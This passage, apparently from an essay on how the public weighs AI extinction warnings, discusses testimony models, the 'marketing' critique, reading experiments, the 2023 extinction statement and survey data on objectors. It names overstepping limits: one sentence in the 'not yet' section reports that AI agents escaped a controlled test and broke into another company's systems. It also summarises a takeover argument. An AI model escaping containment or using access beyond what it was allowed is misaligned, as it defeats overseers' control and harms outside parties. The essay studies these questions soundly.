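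With the original 50% trust in each speaker, each extra speaker multiplies the odds on the claim by (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a), or about 5.7, provided the speakers are independent. Two speakers raise the reader's belief in the claim from 2% to about 40%, and three raise it to about 79%. Trust in each speaker falls to 9% after one warning, then recovers to 33% after two and 65% after three. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same U-shape in participants' trust, which fell after a source made an unlikely report and rose as other sources backed it up. Trust fell again when participants learned that the sources had a shared background, such as the same poor school.

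The result depends heavily on how independent the speakers are. If three speakers learned to think about the subject in the same way, so that either all are reliable or none are, but each decides separately what to say, then a³ replaces a in the formulas and the reader ends up at about 29% instead of 79%. If two of the three only repeat the third, they add nothing and the reader stays at 10%. A long list of experts who warn of extinction could therefore be overwhelming evidence or little stronger than one person's opinion.

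The people who warn of this risk may not have reached their views independently. Joseph Carlsmith worried that most of the people he discussed the risk with already shared his concern. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the bold claims AI researchers have made since the field began partly to vague theoretical assumptions and to their worldviews, which could lead many of them to the same mistake. Hundreds of people signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, and readers can't tell from the names who reached the conclusion alone.

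People who read the same books can still check the argument separately. The model requires only that one expert being wrong doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. Two engineers who went to the same university can be good independent checks on a bridge if the university taught them well.

Experts who dismissed the risk may not have judged it independently either. The AI researcher who wrote *Facing AI extinction* (2023) for New Scientist knew the arguments about power-seeking before 2012, but assumed that other researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the writer thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and many didn't know the arguments they were dismissing. This is one insider's impression, not a survey, but if it is even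 partly right, anyone who counted the field's lack of concern as thousands of separate judgements made the same error.

An ordinary reader can't easily find out which experts worked through the argument themselves. This may partly explain why the argument from expert opinion did poorly in a 2024 experiment that compared arguments for existential risk from AI.

### Whether company warnings are marketing

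Many of those who warn about extinction are building the technology, which critics find suspicious. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in the online magazine Undark in 2023 that AI companies benefit from the warnings in two ways. It costs them less to discuss a hypothetical catastrophe than to deal with bias, surveillance and lost jobs now. The warnings also imply that the technology is very powerful, which gives businesses and governments a reason not to be left behind, and so "doomsaying is great marketing". Calo thinks most signers of the 2023 statement, some of whom are his friends, are genuinely concerned, and he doesn't accuse them of lying.

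In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a harsher version of the charge for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. He argues that tobacco companies fended off regulation by calling for more research, and that AI companies do it by directing attention to future risks and away from present harms. His evidence is partly the timing. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives including Elon Musk called for a pause on new language models and then didn't pause. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the language of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules. He thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked, rather than secretly planning it together.

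In the model, this charge raises a, the chance that a company would give the warning even if it weren't true, and lowers r. A reader who sets a at 90% and r at 20% raises their belief only from 2% to about 2.5% on hearing a company's warning. Nearly ignoring the warning in this way seems reasonable for someone who accepts Calo's argument. But belief doesn't fall below 2%, because in Bovens and Hartmann's model a company's motive to exaggerate can make its warning worthless as evidence of danger but can't make it evidence of safety.

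Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model does allow a warning to lower belief in the danger. The listener is unsure how reliable the speaker is and considers every level from always right to always wrong. M is the average probability, across these levels, that the speaker reports the truth. If the listener's prior belief is h, the new belief is Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)). At M = 50%, the report leaves belief unchanged. At M = 30%, a warning lowers belief from 2% to about 0.9%, just as a used-car dealer's praise for one car might make a buyer prefer the other. A stranger's M can also fall below 50% just because the stranger makes a surprising claim. If the listener starts out thinking every level of reliability equally likely, M is 50%, and the first warning leaves belief at 2% but lowers M to 34%. If the stranger repeats the warning, belief falls to about 1%.

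Collins and colleagues, who include Olsson, see their results as support for this model, since learning that an unreliable person had made a claim lowered belief in it. A simpler possibility is that people gave an anonymous claim some credit at first because they presumed that whoever made it had grounds, then withdrew that credit when they learned the speaker was a drug addict. Merdes and colleagues also find it troubling that in this model a listener's starting assumptions can determine whether the same report counts for or against a claim.

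A company's warning is evidence against the danger only if the company is more likely to give it when AI is safe than when AI is dangerous. This could be true, since a company that knew its product was deadly might keep quiet, as tobacco companies did. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that it is, because a company that wants publicity wants it whether or not AI is dangerous. Critics who say "they only say that to sell it" have given a good reason to disregard the speaker, but no reason to think the claim false.

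The companies' defenders reply that the executives may believe what they say. A reader who commented on Calo's article suggested that the signers see a collective action problem, in which no company can stop safely unless the others do. This would explain why people who called for a pause carried on working, so their behaviour is poor evidence for either side. Calo also finds it telling that Sam Altman warned OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome. That warning is poor evidence too, because a cynic would make it, but so might a sincere executive who thought the particular rules were bad. The commenter also observed that halting AI development would prevent its present harms, which makes warning of existential risk an odd way to distract people from them.

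Kayser-Bril himself mentions that the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. If companies normally hide the dangers of their products, a company that advertises them is doing something unusual, and readers should discount its warnings less than the critics suppose, unless the warnings are as profitable as the critics say. Neither side has shown how profitable they are. Readers should also apply some discount to organisations that campaign about the present harms of algorithms, because they too have something to gain from persuading people that existential risk is a distraction.

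### When early dismissal is reasonable

A busy person who hears a claim must decide whether to look into it, as well as what to believe. Krueger starts from this problem in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He suspects that many machine learning researchers have never spent time on the subject, and says they may be partly right not to, since even considering an argument takes time and effort. He lists eight rules of thumb that usually work well and that count against the extinction claim.

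Some of these objections concern how likely the claim is to begin with. People who predict disaster from a new technology have a poor record, extreme predictions usually fail, and a researcher whose own systems are "dumb as doorknobs" has no experience of anything that could outwit people. Others concern who is speaking, because the warnings come from famous outsiders instead of experts and the idea seems to come from Hollywood. The remaining three concern whether further study would help, because nobody has described concretely how the disaster would happen, nobody can test the claim, and the disaster is too far off to prepare for.

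Krueger wrote the list from the point of view of someone with little exposure to the subject, and says that many of the reactions contain misunderstandings. For instance, experts had already voiced concern when he wrote it. A safety researcher objected in the comments that some of the heuristics were straw men. Another commenter thought that the list came close to mocking the objections, and that "it's not empirically testable" contains a good point, because research goes better when people can quickly find out that they are wrong. The lack of such feedback had kept this commenter out of AI safety for years. But a rule of trusting only tested claims fails for any warning that people must act on before they can see the result.

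*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* tries to state the gut reaction in its strongest form. Human prosperity has grown for about 12,000 years through all kinds of disasters, and extinction would end that trend. Even very good theories often turn out wrong in ways their supporters didn't foresee. Ideas from science fiction deserve extra suspicion because a good film can spread a bad idea that would usually have disappeared before most people heard of it. People who warn about AI also gain status or donations when others believe them, so their arguments should be given less weight.

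The argument about theories seems the strongest of these, and the essay's author applies it in the comments. The author thinks someone who fully accepted Yudkowsky's picture of AI would put the risk at around 99%. After allowing for the way theories fail, the author puts it at about 60%, with a 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right and a 40% chance of catastrophe for some other reason. That is much lower than 99%, but it is still an emergency. The argument from history is weaker. Other commenters replied that most species have died out, and that no civilisation could have a record of its own extinction to learn from.

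The economist Tyler Cowen objects to the length of the argument. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), which he first posted on his blog that March as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen says that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and nobody can foresee what AI will lead to. He adds that it is easier to imagine destruction than how a complicated world will hold together, so people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism. He advises particular suspicion of a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" that people first discussed on LessWrong eleven years earlier. Listeners experience inferential distance as this kind of long argument built on unfamiliar concepts, and Cowen treats it as a reason to stop listening. He supports practical work on making AI safe, and has funded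 some.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody could predict what would happen, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring. Saying that extinction is only one possibility among many doesn't help either, since anyone can make its share smaller by inventing more possibilities. The historical record points to different risks depending on the comparison. None of a hundred or so major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero, but in Alexander's telling each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. He says Cowen needs to argue for one comparison over the other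 and hasn't.

Alexander's own estimate was 33%, so he also expected humanity to survive. His weakest point is the advice to put 50% on any statement one knows nothing about. "Bloxors are greeblic" and "bloxors are greeblic and heavy" can't both deserve 50% unless every greeblic bloxor is certain to be heavy. He had just criticised people for dividing up possibilities arbitrarily, and his advice does the same by dividing them into true and false.

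Cowen is right that length can count against an argument, as Carlsmith showed by multiplying the probabilities of his six premises. But Carlsmith arrives at a number that others can dispute, whereas Cowen says only that the risk is "distant", like every other possible future. An argument about something unprecedented will probably need some new concepts whether it is right or wrong, so their novelty is a weak reason to reject it.

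Basing an initial estimate on history is sensible as long as the estimate isn't exactly zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that because forecasters use past frequencies and humans have never gone extinct, estimates of the danger from technology "ought to start from zero". If the starting belief, h, is zero in Bovens and Hartmann's formula, belief stays at zero however many reliable people give the warning. A reader who starts at 2%, or at one in a thousand, can dismiss the first speaker and still change their mind later.

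Early dismissal does most harm to people whose starting beliefs are wrong, because they will distrust the people who could correct them. Participants in the 2018 experiments trusted a speaker less only because he said something they didn't expect; they had never caught him in a mistake. Collins and colleagues warn that two groups who treat each other like this will drift further apart. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, which simulated listeners who judge witnesses by how well their reports fit prior expectations, also found conditions in which this strategy fails systematically. A reader can reduce the danger by asking someone they already trust to examine the argument. Krueger similarly thinks that researchers who have only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk shouldn't refuse a well-made case from a person they respect, though he is unsure whether they otherwise owe the subject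 any attention.

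## The reading experiments: how readers check plausibility before they weigh evidence

Readers may react to a surprising claim before they decide what they think of it. Psychologists who study reading use the term "validation" for a routine, largely involuntary check of each sentence against what the reader knows and believes. They can't isolate this check by asking for opinions, as the 2018 experiments on trust did, because the question makes people stop and think. They need a task that doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

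### Judging the spelling of a false sentence

Around 1990, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people first accept whatever they understand and only afterwards, with some effort, reject what is false. In his experiments, participants learned invented facts, such as facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, and saw which ones were false. When a second task distracted them, they later tended to mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse.

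Nobody knows anything about glarks, though. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, argued that people can reject a false sentence almost at once if they have relevant knowledge to compare it with. They tested this with what they called the epistemic Stroop task ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). In the original Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they slow down when the word is the name of some other colour, because they can't help reading it. The new version works like this:

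1. Words appear one at a time on a screen, each for three quarters of a second. Three words make a simple sentence that is obviously true or obviously false, in the style of "Perfume contains scents" or "Soft soap is edible".
2. At one of the words a tone sounds, and the participant presses a key for "yes" if the word is spelled correctly or "no" if it isn't.
3. In the sentences that count, the tone comes with the last word, which is when the participant can first tell whether the sentence is true. Half of these last words have one wrong, missing or extra letter.
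4. The researchers compare how long correct answers take after true and false sentences.

Other sentences stop at the first or second word, so that participants don't just wait for the third. The 32 students in this experiment took 893 milliseconds on average to answer "yes" after a false sentence and 744 after a true one. Their "no" answers were slower after false sentences too, but by only 46 milliseconds. Richter and colleagues infer that reading something false prompts a silent "no", which interferes with pressing "yes".

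*Validating the truth of propositions* raises the simpler possibility that participants reacted to "soap" next to "edible" without judging whether the sentence was true. None of the sentences contained a "not", so the words in the false ones also fitted together badly. "Soap is not edible" would separate the two explanations, because it is true but pairs the same words. Richter and colleagues had checked that the words in their true and false sentences were about equally associated, judging by how words occur together in large collections of text. This only partly answers the objection, because two closely associated words can still fit together badly.

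Even if the silent "no" is real, a delay of 150 milliseconds does not show that readers would stop reading. The participants were also reading about things that everybody is sure of, but validation needs something in memory to compare a sentence with. Someone who has never thought about how engineers train AI systems has little to compare a sentence about training with, so there is no obvious reason to expect an involuntary "no". The same person probably has firm beliefs about whether everyone is about to die. If readers recoil from the extinction claim, it is more likely because the conclusion conflicts with what they believe than because the steps are unfamiliar. Gilbert's results even suggest that a distracted reader may come away believing unfamiliar steps that are wrong.

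### When truth and belief conflict

Everyone believes the true sentences about soap, so those sentences can't show whether readers react to falsehood or just to disagreement. In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) separated the two in four experiments with German readers. They chose public controversies such as climate change, cannabis and vegan diets for children, and for each one wrote a true and a false claim for each side. On plant-based fuels, the true claim in favour was that replacing fossil fuels with biomass can reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and the false one was that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel. Participants first said which side they leaned towards, so the researchers knew which claims agreed with each person's beliefs.

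In the first experiment, 73 students judged 56 claims true or false as quickly as they could. The second repeated the task with 50 people from an online panel, and the fourth, which had 226 participants, included the same task with fewer topics.

| Share of claims that participants judged true | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, on the reader's side | 86% | 86% | 80% |
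| False, on the reader's side | 56% | 60% | 47% |
| True, on the other side | 58% | 59% | 62% |
| False, on the other side | 37% | 29% | 31% |

In the first two experiments, participants accepted false claims that supported their own side about as often as true claims that supported the other side. When they judged either kind of claim correctly, they took around half a second longer on a fourteen-word sentence than when a claim's truth matched their beliefs.

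In the table's second and fourth experiments, people could still tell true claims from false ones, accepting the true ones about 30 percentage points more often, whichever side the claim supported. But they were also more likely to call any claim true if it supported their own side. If people read claims about AI the same way, a sceptical reader may set a higher bar for every claim in a book about extinction and still be able to tell its better arguments from its worse ones.

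The third experiment, with 84 participants, used a version of the Stroop task. Claims appeared word by word, and participants only had to say whether the last word was blue. "Yes" answers took 50 milliseconds longer after false claims than after true ones, and 26 milliseconds longer after claims that conflicted with the reader's beliefs than after claims that agreed with them. The delay came from claims that were false and also conflicted with the reader's beliefs. Disagreement had no clear effect when the claim was true, and falsehood had no clear effect when the reader agreed with the claim.

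The fourth experiment found much the same pattern and tested whether participants knew the relevant facts. They answered 30 of 40 questions correctly on average, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, this evidence is weaker than the evidence from deliberate judgements. In both the third and fourth experiments, the crucial statistical result only just passed the usual threshold. In the third, conflict with beliefs also slowed "no" answers at least as much as "yes" answers. One would expect that if unwelcome claims were simply distracting, but not if they prompted a silent "no".

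Abendroth and Richter suggest, citing the fourth experiment in particular, that accuracy may matter less than agreement with beliefs when people validate claims on such topics. That experiment's results fit this poorly. Overall, false claims slowed "yes" answers, but claims that contradicted participants' beliefs did not. When participants judged claims deliberately, truth made about twice as much difference as belief, though they had just taken the test of facts, which may have brought the facts to mind. A narrower conclusion has better support, that people seem less likely to notice without trying that a claim is false when it agrees with their beliefs. This applies as much to people who already expect a catastrophe from AI as to people who laugh at the idea.

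### When an expert makes an implausible claim

Using an expert to get an implausible claim past this check can backfire, as Wertgen and Richter (2020) found in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*. Their participants read short stories about everyday life. In one, Sandra takes her children to a planetarium and tells them either that Jupiter is the biggest planet in the solar system or that the sun is. The story describes her as knowing either a lot about astronomy or almost nothing.

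In the first experiment, 34 people rated how plausible the statements were, from 1 to 7. True statements averaged 5.72 when an expert made them and 5.00 when the speaker had little knowledge. False statements seemed less plausible coming from the expert, averaging 2.41 compared with 2.72 for the other speaker. In the second experiment, 59 people read the stories at their own pace. They took 183 milliseconds longer to read a false sentence when an expert said it, and were still 156 milliseconds slower on the next sentence, which was the same in every version. The speaker's expertise made no clear difference to reading time for true sentences.

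These effects are small, and the ratings are ambiguous. Asking how plausible Sandra's statement is may partly mean asking how plausible it is that an astronomer would say it. But the results at least suggest that expertise doesn't simply add to a claim's credibility.

An earlier study by Foy and colleagues found the opposite. In one of their stories, somebody at a party says there are wolves in the yard, and readers read the sentence faster when the speaker was sober than when he was on drugs. Wertgen and Richter think the results differ because of what readers could check. Wolves in a yard are unlikely but possible, and the reader has only the speaker's word for it, whereas most people already know that the sun isn't a planet. They suggest that a credible speaker helps a claim that is somewhat implausible but hurts one that is too implausible. They didn't vary plausibility gradually in one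 experiment, so this remains a hypothesis.

It would explain why the same expert warning about AI convinces some readers that the danger is worth considering and strikes others as absurd. For a reader with no settled view of what AI will be able to do, the claim about extinction is like the one about the wolves. Another reader may be as sure that computers only do what somebody programmed them to do as that the sun is a star. This reader will think a famous scientist who disagrees has lost his judgement, and a more famous scientist may make the reaction worse. More signatures or better credentials won't help with such a reader, who first needs a reason to doubt the belief about computers.

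### When readers make the effort

Tobias Richter and Johanna Maier combine the involuntary check and deliberate thought in a two-step model of validation. In the first step, readers unintentionally give more attention to information they find plausible. They process it more fully than implausible information and are more likely to make it part of their mental picture of what the text describes. Implausible sentences still slow readers down, but the model treats this delay as a brief disruption, after which most readers carry on without working out what was wrong.

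The second step is optional. Readers with the time, knowledge and motivation can go back to the implausible information, look for support for it and think through what would have to be true. Those who skip this step will usually understand the side they already favoured better than the other, even if they had no wish to defend it.

People's purpose in reading appears to affect how they treat a text they disagree with. In a 2016 experiment by Maier and Richter, undergraduates read two opposing texts on whether mobile phones damage health. Those who expected to write a summary spent longer on the text they agreed with, while those who expected to write an argumentative essay divided their time evenly and more often examined the opposing text critically.

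Knowledge seems to help as well. Jennifer Wiley found in 2005 that people who knew little about a controversy remembered more of the arguments on their own side, while people who knew a lot remembered about as many from each. Inferential distance may matter here after all, because a reader who lacks the background may not remember the unwelcome arguments long enough to weigh them. In other experiments she ran, the imbalance disappeared when the arguments for the two sides alternated instead of appearing one side at a time. A debate in print might therefore give both the extinction claim and the objections to it a fairer hearing than a book by one of the claim's supporters would.

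The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to explain persuasion, also concerns when people make this effort. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are willing and able to do so take the central route and judge the arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Collins and colleagues summarise a classic experiment by Petty and colleagues on the effect of personal relevance. The strength of the arguments decided how persuasive a message was when the subject affected participants personally, but the reliability of the source decided it when the subject had little to do with their own lives.

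Before people experience a danger as personally relevant, they have to think it might be real, and fairly soon. Extinction would affect a reader as much as anything could, but one whose immediate reaction to the claim is "no" may feel no need to look at even a strong argument for it. A reader who is willing to look but can't follow a step of the argument is left with the peripheral route.

The two routes are less separate than they sound. Collins and colleagues point out that some good arguments consist almost entirely of information about sources, such as the argument that climate change is real because climate scientists agree that it is. They also cite experiments in which people considered both the content and the source even when reading about invented situations that didn't matter to them. Later versions of the model allow sources to affect how much people think. When several sources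 support a claim, people tend to think about it for longer, which makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. A warning with many signatories could benefit from this only if readers also see an argument.

### People who never reach the argument

Even people who are paid to read don't always do so carefully. Abendroth and Richter excluded 30 of the 80 people they recruited for their second experiment because they took part more than once, didn't finish, or failed simple checks such as an instruction to choose answer 3. The remaining 50 got about one in eight comprehension questions wrong, though these only required them to recognise the topic of a claim they had just read.

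People who share a link on social media without reading it may agree with the headline, find it funny, or want to provoke someone, so we can't use counts of unread links to measure how many people rejected a claim on sight. The counts still matter to a writer whose case depends on material several paragraphs into an article, because people who don't open the link won't see it.

The experiments also used very short sentences, from a three-word sentence about soap to sentences about public controversies that averaged fourteen words. A headline about extinction is about that long, so the experiments may be a fair guide to the first second or two of reading one, but not to reading a chapter, where an author can answer the reader's first objection before moving to the next step. Abendroth and Richter expect similar effects with longer texts and social media posts, but haven't tested this.

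None of these experiments used a claim about AI catastrophe, and such a claim wouldn't fit their design neatly. The researchers compared claims they knew to be true with claims they knew to be false, and nobody can yet sort predictions of human extinction that way. They could still put a sentence such as "AI could wipe out humanity" into the Stroop task and compare people who had earlier called it likely with people who had called it absurd. Testing each step of the argument separately would be more useful. If sceptics hesitated only at the conclusion, and not at sentences about how engineers train AI systems, their first reaction would have little to do with the number of unfamiliar steps. Reading times still wouldn't show whether sceptics went on to consider the argument fairly.

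## The 2023 extinction statement and the people who disagreed with it

In the spring of 2023, the extinction claim reached the general public twice in about two months. TIME magazine first published an essay that gave some reasons for the claim, by a writer most readers had never heard of. Some of the best-known people in AI then signed a one-sentence statement that gave no reasons.

### The essay in TIME and the White House briefing

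TIME published Yudkowsky's essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, on 29 March. That week more than a thousand people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

He asked readers to accept that if anyone builds an AI much more intelligent than people under anything like present conditions, by far the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. As a remedy, he proposed that governments end all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and be willing to destroy a data centre that breaks the ban. He said nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary. A reader can find the prediction plausible and still be appalled by the remedy, so a hostile reader doesn't necessarily reject the extinction claim.

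Yudkowsky argued that an AI that doesn't care about people would still have uses for the atoms they are made of, and he compared a conflict with such an AI to the 11th century fighting the 21st. But he mostly asserted that present methods would produce an AI that doesn't care, and barely explained how training could lead to the wrong aims, which is the step a newcomer is most likely to need help with. One commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay reported that lay readers found it overwrought because links in the argument were missing. That is only an anecdote, but it is what one would expect if Yudkowsky had made the mistake he described in 2007.

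The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay at a White House press briefing (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*). Asher's headline suggests that the president's press secretary laughed at the idea of extinction, but the White House transcript shows a more complicated exchange.

Doocy began with the open letter, asking whether the administration would regulate AI. Nobody laughed. Jean-Pierre replied at some length, citing principles on safety and civil rights that the administration had issued the previous October and a "comprehensive process" that was under way. Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky's organisation) was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed. Jean-Pierre laughed too, and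 remarked on his delivery. Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She cited the comprehensive process again, said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and thanked him "for the drama".

She never said that the claim was false, and she answered the extinction question much as she answered the question about the letter. The laughter is harder to interpret. Doocy had phrased his question as a joke, and people may laugh at a deadpan line about everyone dying whatever they think of the odds. He raised both warnings within a minute or so, and the milder one got a straight answer while the extreme one got a laugh. That difference fits the discounting model, but his tone had changed along with the claim.

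The inferential distance in that room was very large. Doocy stated the conclusion without any of the argument, then asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. The argument for extinction risk doesn't require an AI to be conscious, so anyone who first heard of it through this exchange came away with the wrong idea of what they were being asked to believe.

### One sentence and many signatures

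On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement requires a reader to accept much less than the essay does. It contains no probability, date or policy, and no account of how the extinction would happen. Somebody who puts the chance at 1% could sign it, since a 1% chance of human extinction may well deserve the same attention as a pandemic. But the word "alongside" is ambiguous, and this turned out to matter. It could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) encouraged the stronger reading with a headline that described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

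The statement offered only its signatories' names as support for its claim. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but no leaders from Meta did.

The organisers had a reason for leaving the argument out. In the preamble, reproduced in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, they said that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share it. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can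 voice in public without seeming extreme. Yudkowsky had advised supplying the missing steps in 2007, but the Center for AI Safety left them out and chose speakers who would be difficult to call cranks.

That strategy depends on trust in the signatories. The suspicion that such warnings are marketing appeared immediately, in the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), and explaining AI further wouldn't remove it.

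### How many Americans agreed

People who work on AI risk often assume that the public dismisses the extinction claim. Three days after the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, began surveying adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. 2,407 participants passed its attention checks. The researchers estimated how opinion varied with age, education, party and other characteristics, then used census figures to estimate how the whole adult population would answer.

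Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed, and 12% were neutral. Results were similar when people were asked whether they *supported* it, with 58% in favour and 22% against. In another 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same wording, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The lower Harvard figure may reflect the students' age rather than how well informed they were, since Rethink Priorities had found the most disagreement among 18- to 24-year-olds, though most of them still agreed.

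In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%. Joseph Carlsmith, in one of the most careful arguments for the risk, had used six premises to reach an estimate of about 5%, for a somewhat different catastrophe and an earlier date. At least half the public therefore started with a higher estimate than his.

The 15% is only a rough measure of what people believed. The most common answer was about 1%, and some very high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. Rethink Priorities cautions that people who give a percentage may not fully grasp what it implies. The form of the question also affects the answers a great deal. In April, when Rethink Priorities asked people to choose from a scale of words, an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely". In June, when people had to write a percentage, only 13% wrote zero. The April questions covered a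 shorter period, and there had been much news since, but neither seems enough to explain such a large difference. More likely, many people describe a risk of 1 or 2% as "not at all likely".

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, the report on that April poll, Elsey and Moss (2023) also looked for people who believed in the risk but were embarrassed to admit it. They asked participants to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they are afraid to admit. The mean guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of participants said they held the view themselves. This is weak evidence that some people hid their belief, as the organisers of the statement suspected, but participants may just be bad at guessing what others think.

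### What the people who disagreed wrote

Agreement rates don't show why people disagreed, so the think tank Rethink Priorities ran a follow-up survey, described in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety.) It recruited 1,101 new people on Prolific and asked them whether they agreed with the statement and, briefly, why. This time 31.2% disagreed. The researchers didn't weight this sample to match the population, so the figure doesn't mean that opposition had grown.

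Lance Bush sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and David Moss then checked and recoded them. One comment could fall under several themes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Bush and Moss counted only what a person had written. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" may imply that AI won't cause extinction, but they didn't count it as "not extinction" because it doesn't mention extinction.

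The last column below matches each theme to a possible cause of the disagreement, referring to the five steps of the extinction argument. Rethink Priorities did not do this matching.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | What people wrote | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Nuclear war, pandemics or climate change is worse or more urgent | Rival priority |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't wipe people out, though it may do other harm | Flat denial |
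| Not yet | 21.6% | Today's AI is far too weak | Perhaps a missing step: why anyone should prepare early |
| Control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do | Missing step, usually 2 or 4 |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good | Rival priority |
| Not capable | 5.0% | A computer has no consciousness or feelings | Missing step 4 |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | People have watched too many films | Flat denial |
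| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body | Missing step 5 |

The comments about control are the clearest examples of inferential distance. One person wrote, "It will only do as programed", which is a natural thing to think if you are missing step 2, about training. Another, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, couldn't see why nobody would simply shut the computer off, which step 4 is meant to explain. But a few people meant that governments could and would regulate AI, and they could have made that political forecast even if they fully understood the argument.

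"Other priorities" is mostly a different kind of objection, because many of these people objected to the comparison in the second half of the sentence. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another called AI "not nuclear war bad". As Rethink Priorities points out, someone could write either and still want governments to act on AI. The largest group of objectors may therefore include many people who didn't reject the extinction claim. Younger people gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), often with climate change in mind. The researchers found this difference while exploring the data and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

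The "not yet" comments are the hardest to classify. Rethink Priorities thought it striking that so many people went straight from "AI can't do this today" to "we needn't worry about it now". These commenters may never have considered that a solution could take years to find, or they may have had further reasons that they didn't write down, such as confidence that society would have time to react. One commenter remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". That person had known the idea for decades and was judging it by the poor record of such predictions.

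Another person supported "not yet" by saying that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". This was a fair description of what most people had seen AI do in 2023, but it is less accurate now. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. An objection based on what AI can't do needs rechecking as AI improves, and people who made it in 2023 could reasonably have changed their minds without hearing any new argument.

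### How much of the disagreement distance could explain

If everyone who wrote about control, capability or a physical body lacked a step of the argument, inferential distance would account for at most 14.4% of those who disagreed. The actual share would be somewhat less, because at least one comment counted under both control and the missing body. Adding everyone who wrote "not yet" raises the maximum to 36%, and adding the flat denials and the remarks about science fiction raises it to about 62%. But there is no good reason to assume that everyone who flatly denied the claim did so because they lacked an explanation.

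The comments directly support only the lowest figure. Even that figure may be too low, because it counts only what people wrote, and a short comment shows only the objection that came to mind. Someone who writes that nuclear war is worse may also believe that computers do only what people program them to do, but not mention it.

The comments may not show why people disagreed. Rethink Priorities warns that stated reasons can be rationalisations, which people produce afterwards to explain a reaction whose real cause they don't know. The experiments on validation make this a serious possibility. A person may feel an immediate "no" at the word "extinction" and, only when a researcher asks for a reason, say that we could switch the AI off. People may also have several sufficient reasons. Someone who learned why an AI might resist being switched off could then object that climate change is more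 urgent, and still disagree. Finding out whether an objection is what keeps someone from agreeing would require answering it and asking the same person again.

Most people agreed with the statement, which is a further problem for any explanation by inferential distance. The 59% who agreed can't all have known how training could produce misaligned aims, so lack of background evidently doesn't stop people from agreeing with a sentence about extinction. It may make their agreement shallow, since someone who has accepted a conclusion without its reasons has little to say when asked why. The researchers noticed that people who agreed tended to give less informative comments, often just repeating that AI is risky. They didn't code these comments, so nobody knows how many of these people were thinking of a film, a newspaper headline or the argument itself.

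### Concern without prompting

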